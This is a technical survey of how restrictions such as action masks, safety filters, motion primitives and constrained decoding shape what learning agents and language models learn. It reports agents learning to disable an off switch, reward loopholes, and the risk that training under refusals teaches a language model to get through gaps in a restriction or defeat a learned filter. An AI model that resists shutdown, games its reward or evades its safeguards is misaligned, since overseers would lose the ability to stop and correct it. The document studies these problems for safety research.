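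The researchers also used two grid worlds by Leike and colleagues. In the first, an agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct route passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck until the episode ends, which represents someone switching it off. A longer route passes a button that disables the off switch. Disabling the switch earns more reward on average, because the longer route adds only a few steps and avoids the 50% chance of missing the goal. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to press the button. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa didn't, although some Virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated between the two strategies.

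In the second grid world, a bottle of whisky stands on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but random moves then replace 90% of the agent's actions. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two algorithms avoided it. Each algorithm therefore behaved well in one grid world and badly in the other.

Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by deciding separately how to record each kind of intervention. If the software records the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, the random moves become part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. For the off switch, the software should record the action the agent carried out. Krasowski and colleagues compared these ways of recording actions by their effect on reward and interventions, but the choice can also determine whether the agent has a reason to resist being switched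 off.

### What blindness to a restriction costs

An agent that ignores restrictions when it plans has no reason to disable an off switch or deceive a supervisor. But if the owner blocks the hallway, a robot vacuum like this keeps choosing the route through it, even when a slightly longer route is open. It also fails to protect its motors from damage, since damage in this model is another change to its actions.

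How an agent behaves after a restriction is lifted depends on the reward. Suppose a supervisor keeps a car on the road during training, and the reward also penalises leaving the road. A blind agent learns to stay on the road because it never relies on the supervisor. If the reward doesn't penalise the danger, the agent learns the dangerous behaviour and carries it out once the supervisor is gone. In the simulation experiment, the Q-learning agent would then exploit the flaw every time it reached reality.

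The proof that restrictions don't affect what Q-learning learns also requires the agent to carry out every action in every state repeatedly, so that it can learn what those actions are worth. Many safety measures break this condition. A supervisor who intervenes only sometimes may allow it to hold, but a mask that is always on doesn't. The estimated value of an action blocked throughout training stays at its starting value, so the theorem can't predict what the agent will do once the block is removed. In μRTS, for instance, agents trained by a different method went back to making invalid choices when Huang and Ontañón removed the mask.

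### Projection as part of the environment or the policy

Robots usually keep their safety filter after training, so it makes sense to train them with it. When the filter works by projection, designers can treat it as part of the environment or as the policy's final layer, and the agent learns to account for it either way.

For some algorithms, the two versions produce identical updates. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for methods such as A2C, which draw actions at random from a learned distribution and estimate the value of states rather than of individual actions. The updates match because both versions have the same states and rewards, and both compute the gradient using the probability of the original, uncorrected action.

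The versions differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and improves it by following the slope of an estimated value. Because of action aliasing, the policy version always loses the slope in the direction of the correction. The environment version loses it only if the value estimate is perfect, and errors in a real estimate often leave some slope to follow.

Markgraf and colleagues compared two remedies for the policy version. The first adds a term to the training loss equal to the squared distance between the original and the corrected action. This term is zero once the action is safe, so it pulls the policy only to the edge of the safe set. The second trains another network to predict future corrections, which lets the policy learn to stay well inside the safe set.

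They tested both with TD3 on a pendulum, a quadrotor, an energy management task and a navigation task, with seven training runs per setup. Without a remedy, the environment version clearly did better on every task except the pendulum. Both remedies improved the policy version on all four tasks. The prediction network did better on the first three, and the distance term did better in navigation, where the best safe action usually lies at the edge. These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method, so a designer who can't tune the weight may see smaller gains. The policy version also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, which makes the environment version a sensible default.

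For the environment version, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent that learns the best policy behind a perfect filter, and keeps the filter afterwards, gets as much reward in the long run as the best policy that is always safe. A perfect filter blocks every action that could lead out of the largest possible safe set and leaves all other actions unchanged. Real filters usually work with a smaller safe set, so the agent can still lose whatever reward the excluded actions would have brought.

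Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal past pillars in one task and drive quickly around a circle in the other. One filter simulated each proposed action and checked that the car could still come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and agents trained with it had final returns that matched or exceeded those of agents without a filter. A faster filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety let some violations through.

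### Removing the filter after training

The theorem by Oh and colleagues covers the policy and filter together, so the policy may still be dangerous without the filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles, using the standard algorithm SAC and a filter that prevented collisions. When they removed the filter, the robots all reached their goals, but at least one collision occurred in 98.3% of episodes.

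The researchers give two reasons. SAC recorded the actions the robots proposed, so an unsafe proposal got credit for the safe movement that replaced it. The filter also kept the robots out of near-collisions, which left no examples of how to escape one.

The researchers addressed both problems by switching to implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from executed actions, and by training the policy to copy the filter. They generated artificial near-collision states and calculated what the filter would do in each, so this copying, called *distillation*, requires no dangerous driving. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision after training with three robots, both in the original task and in a test with 16 robots and two obstacles.

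| Training behind the filter | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% |

Distillation made most of the difference. Distillation alone gave the fewest collisions in the 16-robot tests, but fewer robots reached their goals (92.6%, compared with 99.6% for IQL with distillation).

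Across six settings with one or three robots, policies that used only local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Each setting had 300 episodes, so the true collision rate in any one of them could still be about 1%. Policies that observed the whole scene had collisions in 7 to 8% of episodes in the two hardest settings.

Gadipudi and colleagues also tried training with the filter on while penalising robots for approaching danger. Three robots with momentum trained this way collided in 23 to 67% of episodes once the filter was off. The penalties gave the robots a reason to avoid corrections, but the robots still lacked experience of near-collisions.

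For robots that can change velocity instantly, the researchers prove that small errors don't build up. If the policy never breaks the control barrier condition by more than $\nu$, and the condition uses $\alpha(h) = \alpha h$, the safety margin never falls below $-\nu/\alpha$. With an error of 0.05 m/s and $\alpha = 1$ per second, a robot could intrude at most 5 cm into its safety margin. The same kind of bound for robots with momentum is too loose to be much use at the control rate in these experiments, so the evidence that they are safe comes from the test results.

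### Does this apply to language models?

None of these theorems directly covers the training of large language models. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs are for Q-learning and Sarsa with a separate table entry for every state and action. Markgraf and colleagues leave out PPO, and a variant of PPO called GRPO is a common method for training language models, used in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Oh and colleagues' result preserves any convergence guarantee an algorithm already has, but there is no general guarantee for training a large neural network.

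PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it led to a good result. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, alongside Q-learning and an evolution strategy on a toy problem with three options worth 1, 0 and −1 points. The environment mostly carried out whichever options the policy gave low probability. Q-learning ignored this and always chose the best option, averaging −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better options and averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the modification nor exploited it. The researchers left an explanation to future work.

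For language models, it matters whether a restriction acts on tokens or on commands. Developers often generate text with *top-p sampling*, which blocks the least likely tokens at each step. *Stale but Stable* (2026) warns that if training then calculates probabilities over the full vocabulary, they won't match the probabilities used to generate the text. One solution is to block the same tokens when calculating probabilities in training, which makes the restriction part of the policy. The paper's experiments avoid the problem by turning the blocking off.

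A refused command is more like a filter in the environment. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) describes how search tools are usually treated in training. Retrieved text counts as output from the environment, and the model is trained only on its own tokens. If developers treat refusals the same way, the training record contains the model's proposed command, followed by the refusal. This resembles the setup where Q-learning learns to plan around an intervention.

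By analogy, a language model would learn to take account of refusals. Suppose some responses give up after a refusal and score 0, while others finish the task by another route and score 1. Training reinforces the second group, whether the other route was a permitted tool or a gap in the restriction. The risk of the model learning to exploit gaps is greater when the restriction is itself a learned model. Langlois and Everitt cite a case in which an agent learned to defeat the learned filter used during its training.

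There is little direct evidence on how language models respond to an off switch. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text version of the warehouse grid without explaining its rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored best on the hidden safety measure, but only because it mistook the cell that switches the agent off for an item to collect and walked into it. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but on four other grid worlds, so their experiments don't show whether training would teach a language model to press the button.

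## Building robot behaviour from parameterised motion primitives

Masks and safety filters remove some commands from an agent that could otherwise send any command. Designers can also give the robot only a short list of ready-made movements, called *motion primitives*, such as "reach" or "grasp". The policy fills in each primitive's parameters, such as how far to reach.

### Choosing a movement instead of motor commands

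A policy that controls a robot arm directly sends a new command many times a second, such as a torque for each joint or a small displacement of the gripper. A policy with primitives picks a movement and its parameters, and then a conventional controller runs the arm until the movement ends. Vuong and Pham (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Manipulation Primitives for Robotic Assembly*, write such a policy as a product:

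$$\pi(a_i, x \mid s) = \pi^{d}(a_i \mid s)\;\pi^{c}_i(x \mid s)$$

The first factor is the probability of picking primitive $a_i$ in state $s$. The second is the probability density of the parameters $x$, given that choice.

*Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning via Parameterized Action Primitives* (Dalal, Pathak and Salakhutdinov, 2021) describes how a controller carries out each primitive. For "lift", the only parameter is a height, say 20 cm. The controller adds 20 cm to the gripper's current height to get a target. It then measures how far the gripper is from the target, sends the motors a command that reduces this distance, and repeats both steps a fixed number of times. The policy gets a new camera image only when the primitive has finished, along with any reward earned on the way.

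### One pick-and-place task

With the primitives in Dalal and colleagues' library, a robot arm could move a can from a table into a box 30 cm to the right in five movements.

| Primitive | The policy chooses | The controller fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp from above | Position of the grasp (two numbers), how far to descend, how far to close | The order of moving across, descending and closing |
| Lift | Height | A vertical path |
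| Move | Displacement in three directions | The path to the target |
| Lower | Distance | A vertical path |
| Release | How far to open | The arm's position while the gripper opens |

The controller also fixes the joint torques and the duration of each movement. The policy picks five primitives and sets 10 numbers. If the policy steered the gripper directly, with three coordinates and a grip command at each of 500 steps, it would have to set 2,000 numbers.

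The policy still controls what the movement is for through those 10 numbers, so it can pick up a glass instead of the can, or let go over the floor. The primitives don't prevent these errors because they use only the arm's own position and no information about its surroundings. "Lift" therefore runs the same way whether the gripper is holding the can, nothing or somebody's sleeve.

Primitives are easy to reuse because they don't depend on the surroundings. Dalal and colleagues trained a policy to open a door with a simulated seven-joint arm and then ran it on a six-joint arm, which opened the door every time.

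### Why a dynamic movement primitive reaches its goal

Engineers wrote the movements in that library by hand. A robot can also learn a movement's shape from a person who guides its arm through it. *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi, 2026) surveys more than 700 papers from nearly three decades and presents primitives mainly as a way to store such demonstrations. One major type, the *dynamic movement primitive*, can learn from a single demonstration and then reproduce the movement with a different start or goal.

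For one joint, or one coordinate of the gripper, the equations are

$$\tau \dot u = a\bigl(\beta (g - x) - u\bigr) + (g - x_0)\, f(s), \qquad \tau \dot x = u$$

Here $x$ is the current position, $x_0$ the start, $g$ the goal, $\tau$ the duration and $u$ the velocity multiplied by $\tau$. The first term on the right acts like a damped spring that pulls the joint towards $g$. The *forcing term* $f$ bends the path into the shape of the demonstration:

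$$f(s) = s\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\, \psi_i(s)}{\sum_i \psi_i(s)}, \qquad \tau \dot s = -\alpha s$$

The functions $\psi_i$ are bell-shaped curves that each have the most influence during one part of the movement. The robot learns the weights $w_i$. The variable $s$ starts at 1 and, because $\alpha$ is positive, decays towards 0.

The fraction in $f$ is a weighted average of the $w_i$, so it can never exceed the largest of them, and multiplying it by $s$ makes the forcing term fade away. Only the spring is then left. Engineers set $\beta = a/4$, which makes the spring settle as fast as it can without oscillating. The distance from the goal, $e = x - g$, then follows

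$$\tau^2 \ddot e + a\tau\, \dot e + \tfrac{a^2}{4}\, e = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e(t) = (A + Bt)\, e^{-at/2\tau}$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on the position and velocity at the start. The exponential shrinks faster than $Bt$ grows, so the distance goes to zero from any starting point. With $a = 25$ and $\tau = 1$ second, a gripper at rest 30 cm from its goal is about 4 mm away after half a second.

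A training algorithm can therefore change the weights freely, and the computed movement will still end at $g$. But the proof doesn't limit the path, and large weights can make the arm swing out wide and fast before it settles. The proof also applies only to the computed movement, so an arm that hits a shelf may never reach $g$.

Gutierrez and colleagues describe extensions that deal with some of these problems. One adds a term that steers the movement around obstacles. Another keeps a library of primitives and blends the relevant ones, and a robot arm used this method to return table tennis balls.

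### Learning with a library of primitives

Dalal and colleagues tested whether primitives help a robot learn, using 16 simulated tasks from three collections. The Kitchen tasks include opening a microwave and turning a stove dial, the Metaworld tasks include assembling parts, and the two Robosuite tasks are lifting a block and opening a door. The agents worked from camera images and earned 1 point for completing a task and nothing otherwise. This reward is hard to learn from for an agent that starts with random motor commands, because it will rarely touch the right object.

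In one baseline, the policy steered the gripper directly, and in another it also tuned the controller's settings. Three other baselines learned their skills from recorded data. The table compares primitives with direct control on six Kitchen tasks, using three learning algorithms. Each average covers 90 test runs, 15 per task.

| Algorithm | Average success, direct control | Average success, primitives | Hinged cabinet, direct control | Hinged cabinet, primitives |
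|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 71% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| SAC | 42% | 91% | 0% | 100% |
| PPO | 26% | 94% | 0% | 100% |

Direct control did better than primitives in only one of the 18 comparisons, the light switch with SAC. Of the 50 Metaworld tasks, agents with primitives solved or made progress on 43 after three days of training, while agents with direct control solved 21. Two of the methods that learned skills from demonstrations matched or beat the primitives on easy tasks such as the microwave and the kettle, but made little progress on the stove dial and the hinged cabinet.

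Restricting these agents to motion primitives made them more capable, at least within the training time they had. Part of the advantage comes from measuring efficiency by the number of decisions, since one primitive combines dozens or hundreds of motor steps into a single decision. When the researchers counted motor steps instead, the gap narrowed, but primitives still performed better on every Kitchen task they compared.

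The library also includes a fallback primitive that moves the gripper by any chosen displacement. It was one of the two primitives that trained agents used most, and they couldn't open the hinged cabinet with the purpose-built movements alone. The fallback makes the library a weak safety restriction, because the gripper can still go almost anywhere.

Later work by the same first author, *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (Dalal, 2025), relies less on a fixed library. It uses planners to choose the steps and position the arm, and learned policies to handle the objects.

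### Primitives with force limits

Vuong and Pham used primitives to fit metal and plastic pegs into holes, a task in which force matters. The tightest fit was a square peg 19.96 mm wide in a hole of 19.98 mm. Their 13 primitives include stopping conditions. The arm approaches at 10 mm/s and stops when the force on it exceeds 5 newtons or after two seconds. It searches for the hole by sliding the peg sideways while pressing down with 8 newtons, and the policy may set the stopping force only between 5 and 12 newtons. The arm can push with 6 to 15 newtons to insert the peg.

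They combined these limits with a mask and a penalty. The mask uses a force sensor to determine whether the policy can choose from the primitives for free movement or from those for contact. The penalty reduces the reward when a primitive fails, for example by running out of time.

In simulation, the policy with adjustable primitives reached 60% success with about half as many training samples as one that chose from a larger set of primitives with fixed parameters. The researchers then moved their policies to a real arm without further training and ran 20 trials on each of six pegs. They left out the policy that steered the gripper directly, because excessive contact force made it fail every time. The policy with adjustable primitives succeeded more often than the one with fixed parameters, but it sometimes got stuck when it kept choosing "move until contact" with the peg already touching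 the surface.

The direct policy had no comparable force limits, so this experiment can't separate the benefit of primitives from the benefit of stopping at a set force. A direct policy whose commands passed through a force-limiting controller would have been a closer comparison.

### What a fixed vocabulary costs

In one action, a robot can only make a movement that a primitive in its library describes. Stirring a pot takes a circular movement, but each primitive in Dalal and colleagues' library moves the robot towards a single fixed target. The policy could approximate a circle with straight moves, but an episode in their single-task experiments allows only five actions. If the robot made five equal moves around a circle with a radius of 10 cm, its path would be up to 1.9 cm inside the circle.

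The primitives also run to the end once they start. The arm can't adjust its grip during a lift if a glass starts to slip, and the policy can't stop a movement if someone's hand gets in the way. So a restriction meant to make the robot predictable can remove a reaction that would have made it safer.

Li, Blank and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?*, measured the loss directly. They built a library of 256 short movements taken from demonstrations and applied it to the output of policies that already worked without one. Each time a policy predicts its next stretch of movement, typically up to a second long, their program replaces the prediction with the closest movement in the library. It rotates that movement to face the right way, then adjusts it towards the prediction by a limited amount. Any drop in success shows what the library can't represent.

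They also trained *selectors*, policies that choose from the library themselves and produce their own rotation and correction. If $SR$ is the success rate, $\pi$ the original policy and $L$ the selector, the total loss splits into three parts:

$$SR(\pi) - SR(L) = \underbrace{SR(\pi) - SR_{\text{ref}}}_{\text{vocabulary}} + \underbrace{SR_{\text{ref}} - SR(L_{\text{idx}})}_{\text{choice}} + \underbrace{SR(L_{\text{idx}}) - SR(L)}_{\text{execution}}$$

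The table shows results for three policy designs on 90 simulated tasks. $SR_{\text{ref}}$ is the success of the original policy when it acts through the library. $L_{\text{idx}}$ combines the selector's choice of movement with the original policy's rotation and correction.

| Policy design | Original | Original through library | Hybrid | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 78.8% | 80.2% | 79.3% | 67.1% |
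| Flow matching | 81.9% | 83.4% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Diffusion | 91.7% | 92.9% | 92.4% | 82.0% |

For ACT, the total loss of 11.7 points consists of −1.4 for the vocabulary, 0.9 for the choice and 12.2 for the execution. The first two are within the noise of repeated tests. The selector chose suitable movements but adapted them poorly to the situation.

The movement library barely lowers the success rate, but only because the program may make limited corrections to each movement. When Li and colleagues turned the corrections off, the three original policies succeeded on 59%, 63% and 75% of attempts, a loss of 17 to 20 percentage points. With corrections, the library changed success by an average of +0.6 points across 13 combinations of policy and task collection (95% confidence interval −0.8 to +1.9). On a real arm, the policy succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts with the library and in all 15 without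 it, but this is too few attempts to show a difference.

The library also has to suit the task. When the researchers used the same 256 movements in a different collection of kitchen tasks, success fell by 4 to 8 points because the library lacked some movements those tasks required. A library built from the new collection's demonstrations caused no measurable loss.

Another of their experiments shows the downside of using a movement library as a safety limit. They deleted the fastest quarter of the movements and counted how often the ACT policy still commanded a speed above the cut-off.

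| Correction allowed | Success | Movements above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no library | 79.0% | 28.4% |
| Default | 79.3% | 11.9% |
| Half the default | 69.1% | 4.5% |
| One fifth of the default | 61.0% | 0.8% |
| None | 53.7% | 0% |

The corrections restored some of the speed that the deletion had removed. Only a library without corrections enforced the limit completely, and it lowered success by about 25 points. A controller that capped the speed of the final command would enforce the limit directly and might lower success much less, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

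### What primitives guarantee

A primitive can guarantee limits on speed, force or workspace if the controller enforces them on the final command. These limits hold whatever the policy has learned, but each depends on a condition that designers can easily miss.

| Limit | What the controller has to do |
|---|---|
| Speed | Cap the command after adding any corrections from the policy |
| Force | Measure the contact force often enough, and move slowly enough to stop in time |
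| Workspace | Check the position of the whole arm, including the elbow, along the whole path |

The force condition matters because a stopping threshold takes effect only after the force has passed it. Vuong and Pham's controller runs 1,000 times a second, so at 10 mm/s the peg moves 0.01 mm between readings. If each further millimetre against a stiff contact adds 500 newtons, the force can rise by 5 newtons between readings, or by 50 newtons at 100 mm/s, and it will rise further while the arm stops.

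Limiting the length of each move doesn't limit the workspace either. In Vuong and Pham's library, the longest sideways move lasts two seconds at 10 mm/s, which covers 20 mm. But an episode allows 15 primitives, so the arm could drift almost 30 cm in one direction.

These limits don't give the robot the right goal. An arm that stays within every limit can still put a metal bowl in the microwave. The limits also don't make contact safe, since a push that is harmless with a blunt peg can cause a serious injury with a knife. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own method, which bounds the movement but not its effect on the scene. To rule out collisions, engineers must also verify each motion against a model of the surroundings. Even then, a robot can do harm through a series of permitted movements, for example by lifting a full kettle, carrying it past the edge of the counter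 and letting go.

### A primitive used as a reward

Designers can also use a primitive to guide learning without restricting the robot to it. Johnson, Alessi and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso*, did this with Baloo, a robot torso with two inflatable arms that lifts large boxes by hugging them. They wrote a simple primitive that lowers the torso, reaches around the box, squeezes and lifts. At each step, the agent earned a bonus for acting as the primitive would:

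$$r_{\text{guide}} = 0.1\, e^{-0.5\,\lVert \tilde a - \tilde a^{*} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the agent's action, 13 numbers that set the air pressures and the torso's height, and $\tilde a^{*}$ is the primitive's action. The agent also earned 10 points for lifting the box by half a metre and lost 2 for tipping it over. The agent could ignore the primitive, but fixed ranges for pressure and height still limited its commands.

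Johnson and colleagues chose this approach after struggling to get stable grasps with other reward terms. Training tended to settle on undesirable behaviour, and the large number of possible actions made exploration difficult. The primitive encoded several preferences at once, such as using both arms and not squeezing before the torso was close enough. It only had to guide the agent in a promising direction, so it didn't need to be optimal or even successful. Choosing its two key poses took a few minutes.

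The experiment compared this reward with an ordinary shaped one based on closeness, contact and height. With the shaped reward, the agent's score kept rising during training, but its success rate peaked early. The agent had learned to grab too soon, which often tipped the box. With the primitive as a guide, the success rate during training approached 100%.

In a simulated test with 1,000 new boxes, the researchers also ran the primitive on its own, which shows how a robot limited to that one movement would perform. They then repeated the test with a downward force of 100 newtons that switched on and off every second.

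| Test | Controller | Lifted | Slipped | Tipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | Primitive alone | 93.1% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| Undisturbed | Learned policy | 94.1% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Pushed | Primitive alone | 82.2% | 11.2% | 6.6% |
| Pushed | Learned policy | 85.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Letting the policy depart from the primitive raised the success rate by 1 percentage point without disturbances and by almost 3 with them. The learned policy let fewer boxes slip but tipped more over, often because it reacted too strongly when a box began to slide.

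On the real robot, the policy lifted the box in 22 of 25 attempts without further training. All three failures involved the same narrow box and happened because a protective cover missing from the simulation made the arms jam. Unlike the primitive, the policy had also learned to recover a dropped box. When the researchers knocked a box out of its arms, the robot opened them, approached the box again and lifted it.

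The reward has a loophole that these agents apparently didn't find. Suppose the robot copies the primitive exactly but raises the box only 45 cm, just short of the height that ends the episode, and holds it there. It gets about 84% of the bonus at every step. With the study's discount factor of 0.995, those bonuses add up to almost 17 points, compared with 10 for completing the lift.

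## Constrained decoding for language models

A tool call is a ready-made operation, such as "send email" or "set heater", whose parameters the language model fills in. It is roughly equivalent to a robot's motion primitive. The program that carries out the call usually expects JSON, a text format with named fields inside braces, and one missing brace can make the call unusable. Constrained decoding prevents such errors by applying an action mask to the vocabulary before the model picks each token.

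### From a grammar to a mask

Suppose a home assistant controls a heater, and the only valid calls are `{"heater":"on"}` and `{"heater":"off"}`. Before each token, the software finds all the tokens that keep at least one valid call within reach. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines this set as

$$c(x) = \{v \in \mathcal{V} \mid \exists\, y:\; xvy \in L\}$$

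Here $x$ is the text so far, $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $L$ is the set of valid texts, and $y$ is any text that could follow. The mask sets the probability of every other token to zero.

| Text so far | Examples of allowed tokens | Examples of blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{`, `{"` | `Sure`, `The`, `[` |
| `{"` | `h`, `heat`, `heater` | `cooler`, `"` |
| `{"heater` | `"`, `":"` | `s`, `}` |
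| `{"heater":"` | `o`, `on`, `off` | `maybe`, `high` |
| `{"heater":"on` | `"`, `"}` | `e`, `,` |
| `{"heater":"on"}` | The marker that ends the text | Everything else |

The fourth row is the only one where the model's probabilities affect the text itself. In the other rows, the format fixes the next character, and the probabilities affect only how the text is split into tokens.

For simple formats, the software can use a *finite automaton*, a set of states with a rule for which state each character leads to. The state after `{"heater":"` allows only `o`, and the next state allows `n` or `f`. Before generation starts, the software can trace every token from every state and store the results, so that it only has to look up each mask later. But an automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep track of brackets when there is no limit on how deeply they are nested. Full JSON and most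 programming languages need a context-free grammar, with a parser that tracks which brackets are still open.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports timings for two common tools on five small models. Outlines, which uses automata, took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average to prepare a format and slowed generation by 9 to 13% on four of the models. XGrammar, which compiles a grammar into masks, took 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. With either tool, the output is well-formed as long as the model finishes before reaching its length limit.

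### How masking distorts choices

The mask checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to write one. Suppose a model starts with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its outputs that start with A are valid, while all of those that start with B are. Out of 1,000 unmasked outputs, 900 start with A, of which 9 are valid, and 100 start with B, all of them valid. A therefore begins 9 of the 109 valid outputs, or about 8%.

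With step-by-step masking, the model still picks A 90% of the time, because both tokens can lead to a valid output. The mask then forces the model into the 1% of continuations that are valid.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a formula for this distortion. They define the *feasible mass* $\alpha_t$ as the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step $t$. If $p(z)$ is the model's own probability of writing a valid output $z$, its probability under masking is

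$$q(z) = \frac{p(z)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}$$

In the example, the feasible mass is 1 at the first token. If the mask blocks the invalid continuations at the second token, the feasible mass there is 0.01 after A and 1 after B. Masking therefore multiplies the probability of every valid output that starts with A by 100, which raises their total from 0.009 to 0.9. The total for outputs that start with B stays at 0.1.

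To avoid the distortion, the software would have to weight each token by the chance that the rest of the output turns out valid. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule:

$$p(v \mid x, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid x)\,\frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

where $h(x)$ is the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from $x$, ends up with a valid output. For A this gives $0.9 \times 0.01 / 0.109$, or about 0.08. Calculating $h$ exactly is usually impractical because it involves adding up every possible ending.

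This can happen even when the model's probabilities are uniform. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that writes strings of five random binary digits. If the grammar accepts every string that starts with 1 but only 00000 among those that start with 0, there are 17 valid strings. Masking produces 00000 half the time instead of once in 17.

A simple remedy is to generate without a mask and discard outputs until a valid one appears. This gives exactly the right proportions, but takes about nine attempts on average in the A and B example, and far more when valid outputs are rare. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask on during reinforcement learning and rewards complete outputs, so the model can learn to avoid first tokens that lead to poor endings.

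### Room to reason

Researchers disagree about whether masks also make models worse at solving problems. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that they do. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a limited amount of computation per token, however hard the question is. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to work out the answer in the computation for a single token.

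A language model restricted to a finite set of outputs can provably solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets is probably outside this class. It would be inside only if TC⁰ equalled NL, a class that contains it, which most theorists doubt. A suitable model can solve the problem if it can write down intermediate steps first. The proof doesn't cover formats with infinitely many valid outputs, such as JSON with a free-text field of any length.

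To fix this, they extend the grammar so that a valid output is reasoning followed by an answer in the original format. In practice, CRANE applies the mask only between the opening and closing delimiters that the model writes. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on math word problems with variables in place of numbers. The table averages their results for nine models.

| Method | Correct | Well-formed |
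|---|---|---|
| No mask, answer only | 27.0% | 86.0% |
| Mask, answer only | 28.3% | 96.2% |
| No mask, reasoning first | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| CRANE | 36.7% | 93.7% |

The mask didn't lower the models' accuracy when they answered without reasoning. The loss came from preventing them from reasoning, which CRANE allows again. However, CRANE gives up part of the guarantee, because the mask takes effect only if the model writes the opening delimiter.

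Reddy and colleagues propose a similar remedy in two passes. The model first writes a free draft, then uses that draft as context while writing the structured answer under a mask. They measured each step's effect on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model size | Plain prompt | Format described in prompt | Format described, mask on | Draft, then mask |
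|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Describing the format lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and turning on the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. Drafting first recovered part of the loss for every model.

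Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to low feasible mass. A model that would naturally begin with "The answer is" gives an opening brace very little probability, so forcing the brace changes the distribution a lot. But if every valid output starts with that brace, then by their own formula forcing it divides the probabilities of all valid outputs by the same number, which leaves the relative probabilities of the answers unchanged. One of their examples suggests a simpler explanation. Asked to solve $3(2x-1) = 81$, the masked model answered 27, the result of the first step (dividing 81 by 3), instead of 14. The format had only an answer field, so the model had nowhere to write the remaining steps.

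### The mask or the prompt

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that most of the reported losses come from comparing different prompts and output formats. They prove that if the prompt, format and reasoning stay the same, applying the mask to the answer can't lower the chance that it is correct, provided the correct answer is valid. The proof uses the same formula as Reddy and colleagues, which divides the probability of each valid output by the feasible mass, the total probability of all valid outputs. Because that total is never more than 1, the division can't reduce the probability of any valid output.

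This is compatible with the distortion. Suppose that in the A and B example, outputs starting with B are correct and those starting with A are wrong.

| | Correct | Valid but wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 10% | 0.9% | 89.1% |
| Step-by-step mask | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Discard invalid outputs and retry | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0% |

The mask leaves accuracy at 10%, as the proof allows, but turns nearly all the invalid outputs into valid wrong ones. This is a disadvantage for an agent, because a valid wrong call runs, whereas an invalid call only produces an error message.

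Nguyen and colleagues let models reason freely, then compared masked and unmasked answers based on the same reasoning. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, masking raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9% for plain-text answers and from 89.6% to 91.6% for JSON. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from rules that described the answer itself, such as a requirement that it have exactly four letters. Such rules add information about the task, so these gains don't come from formatting alone. Forcing the reasoning to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's accuracy by 6.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition.

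Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, also trace the loss to the prompt. Every open-weight model they tested reasoned less well when it had to produce structured output. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, and enforcing it with a mask added little. Recent closed models were mostly unaffected. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes this to the tests being easy, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on AIME when it had to use a structured format.

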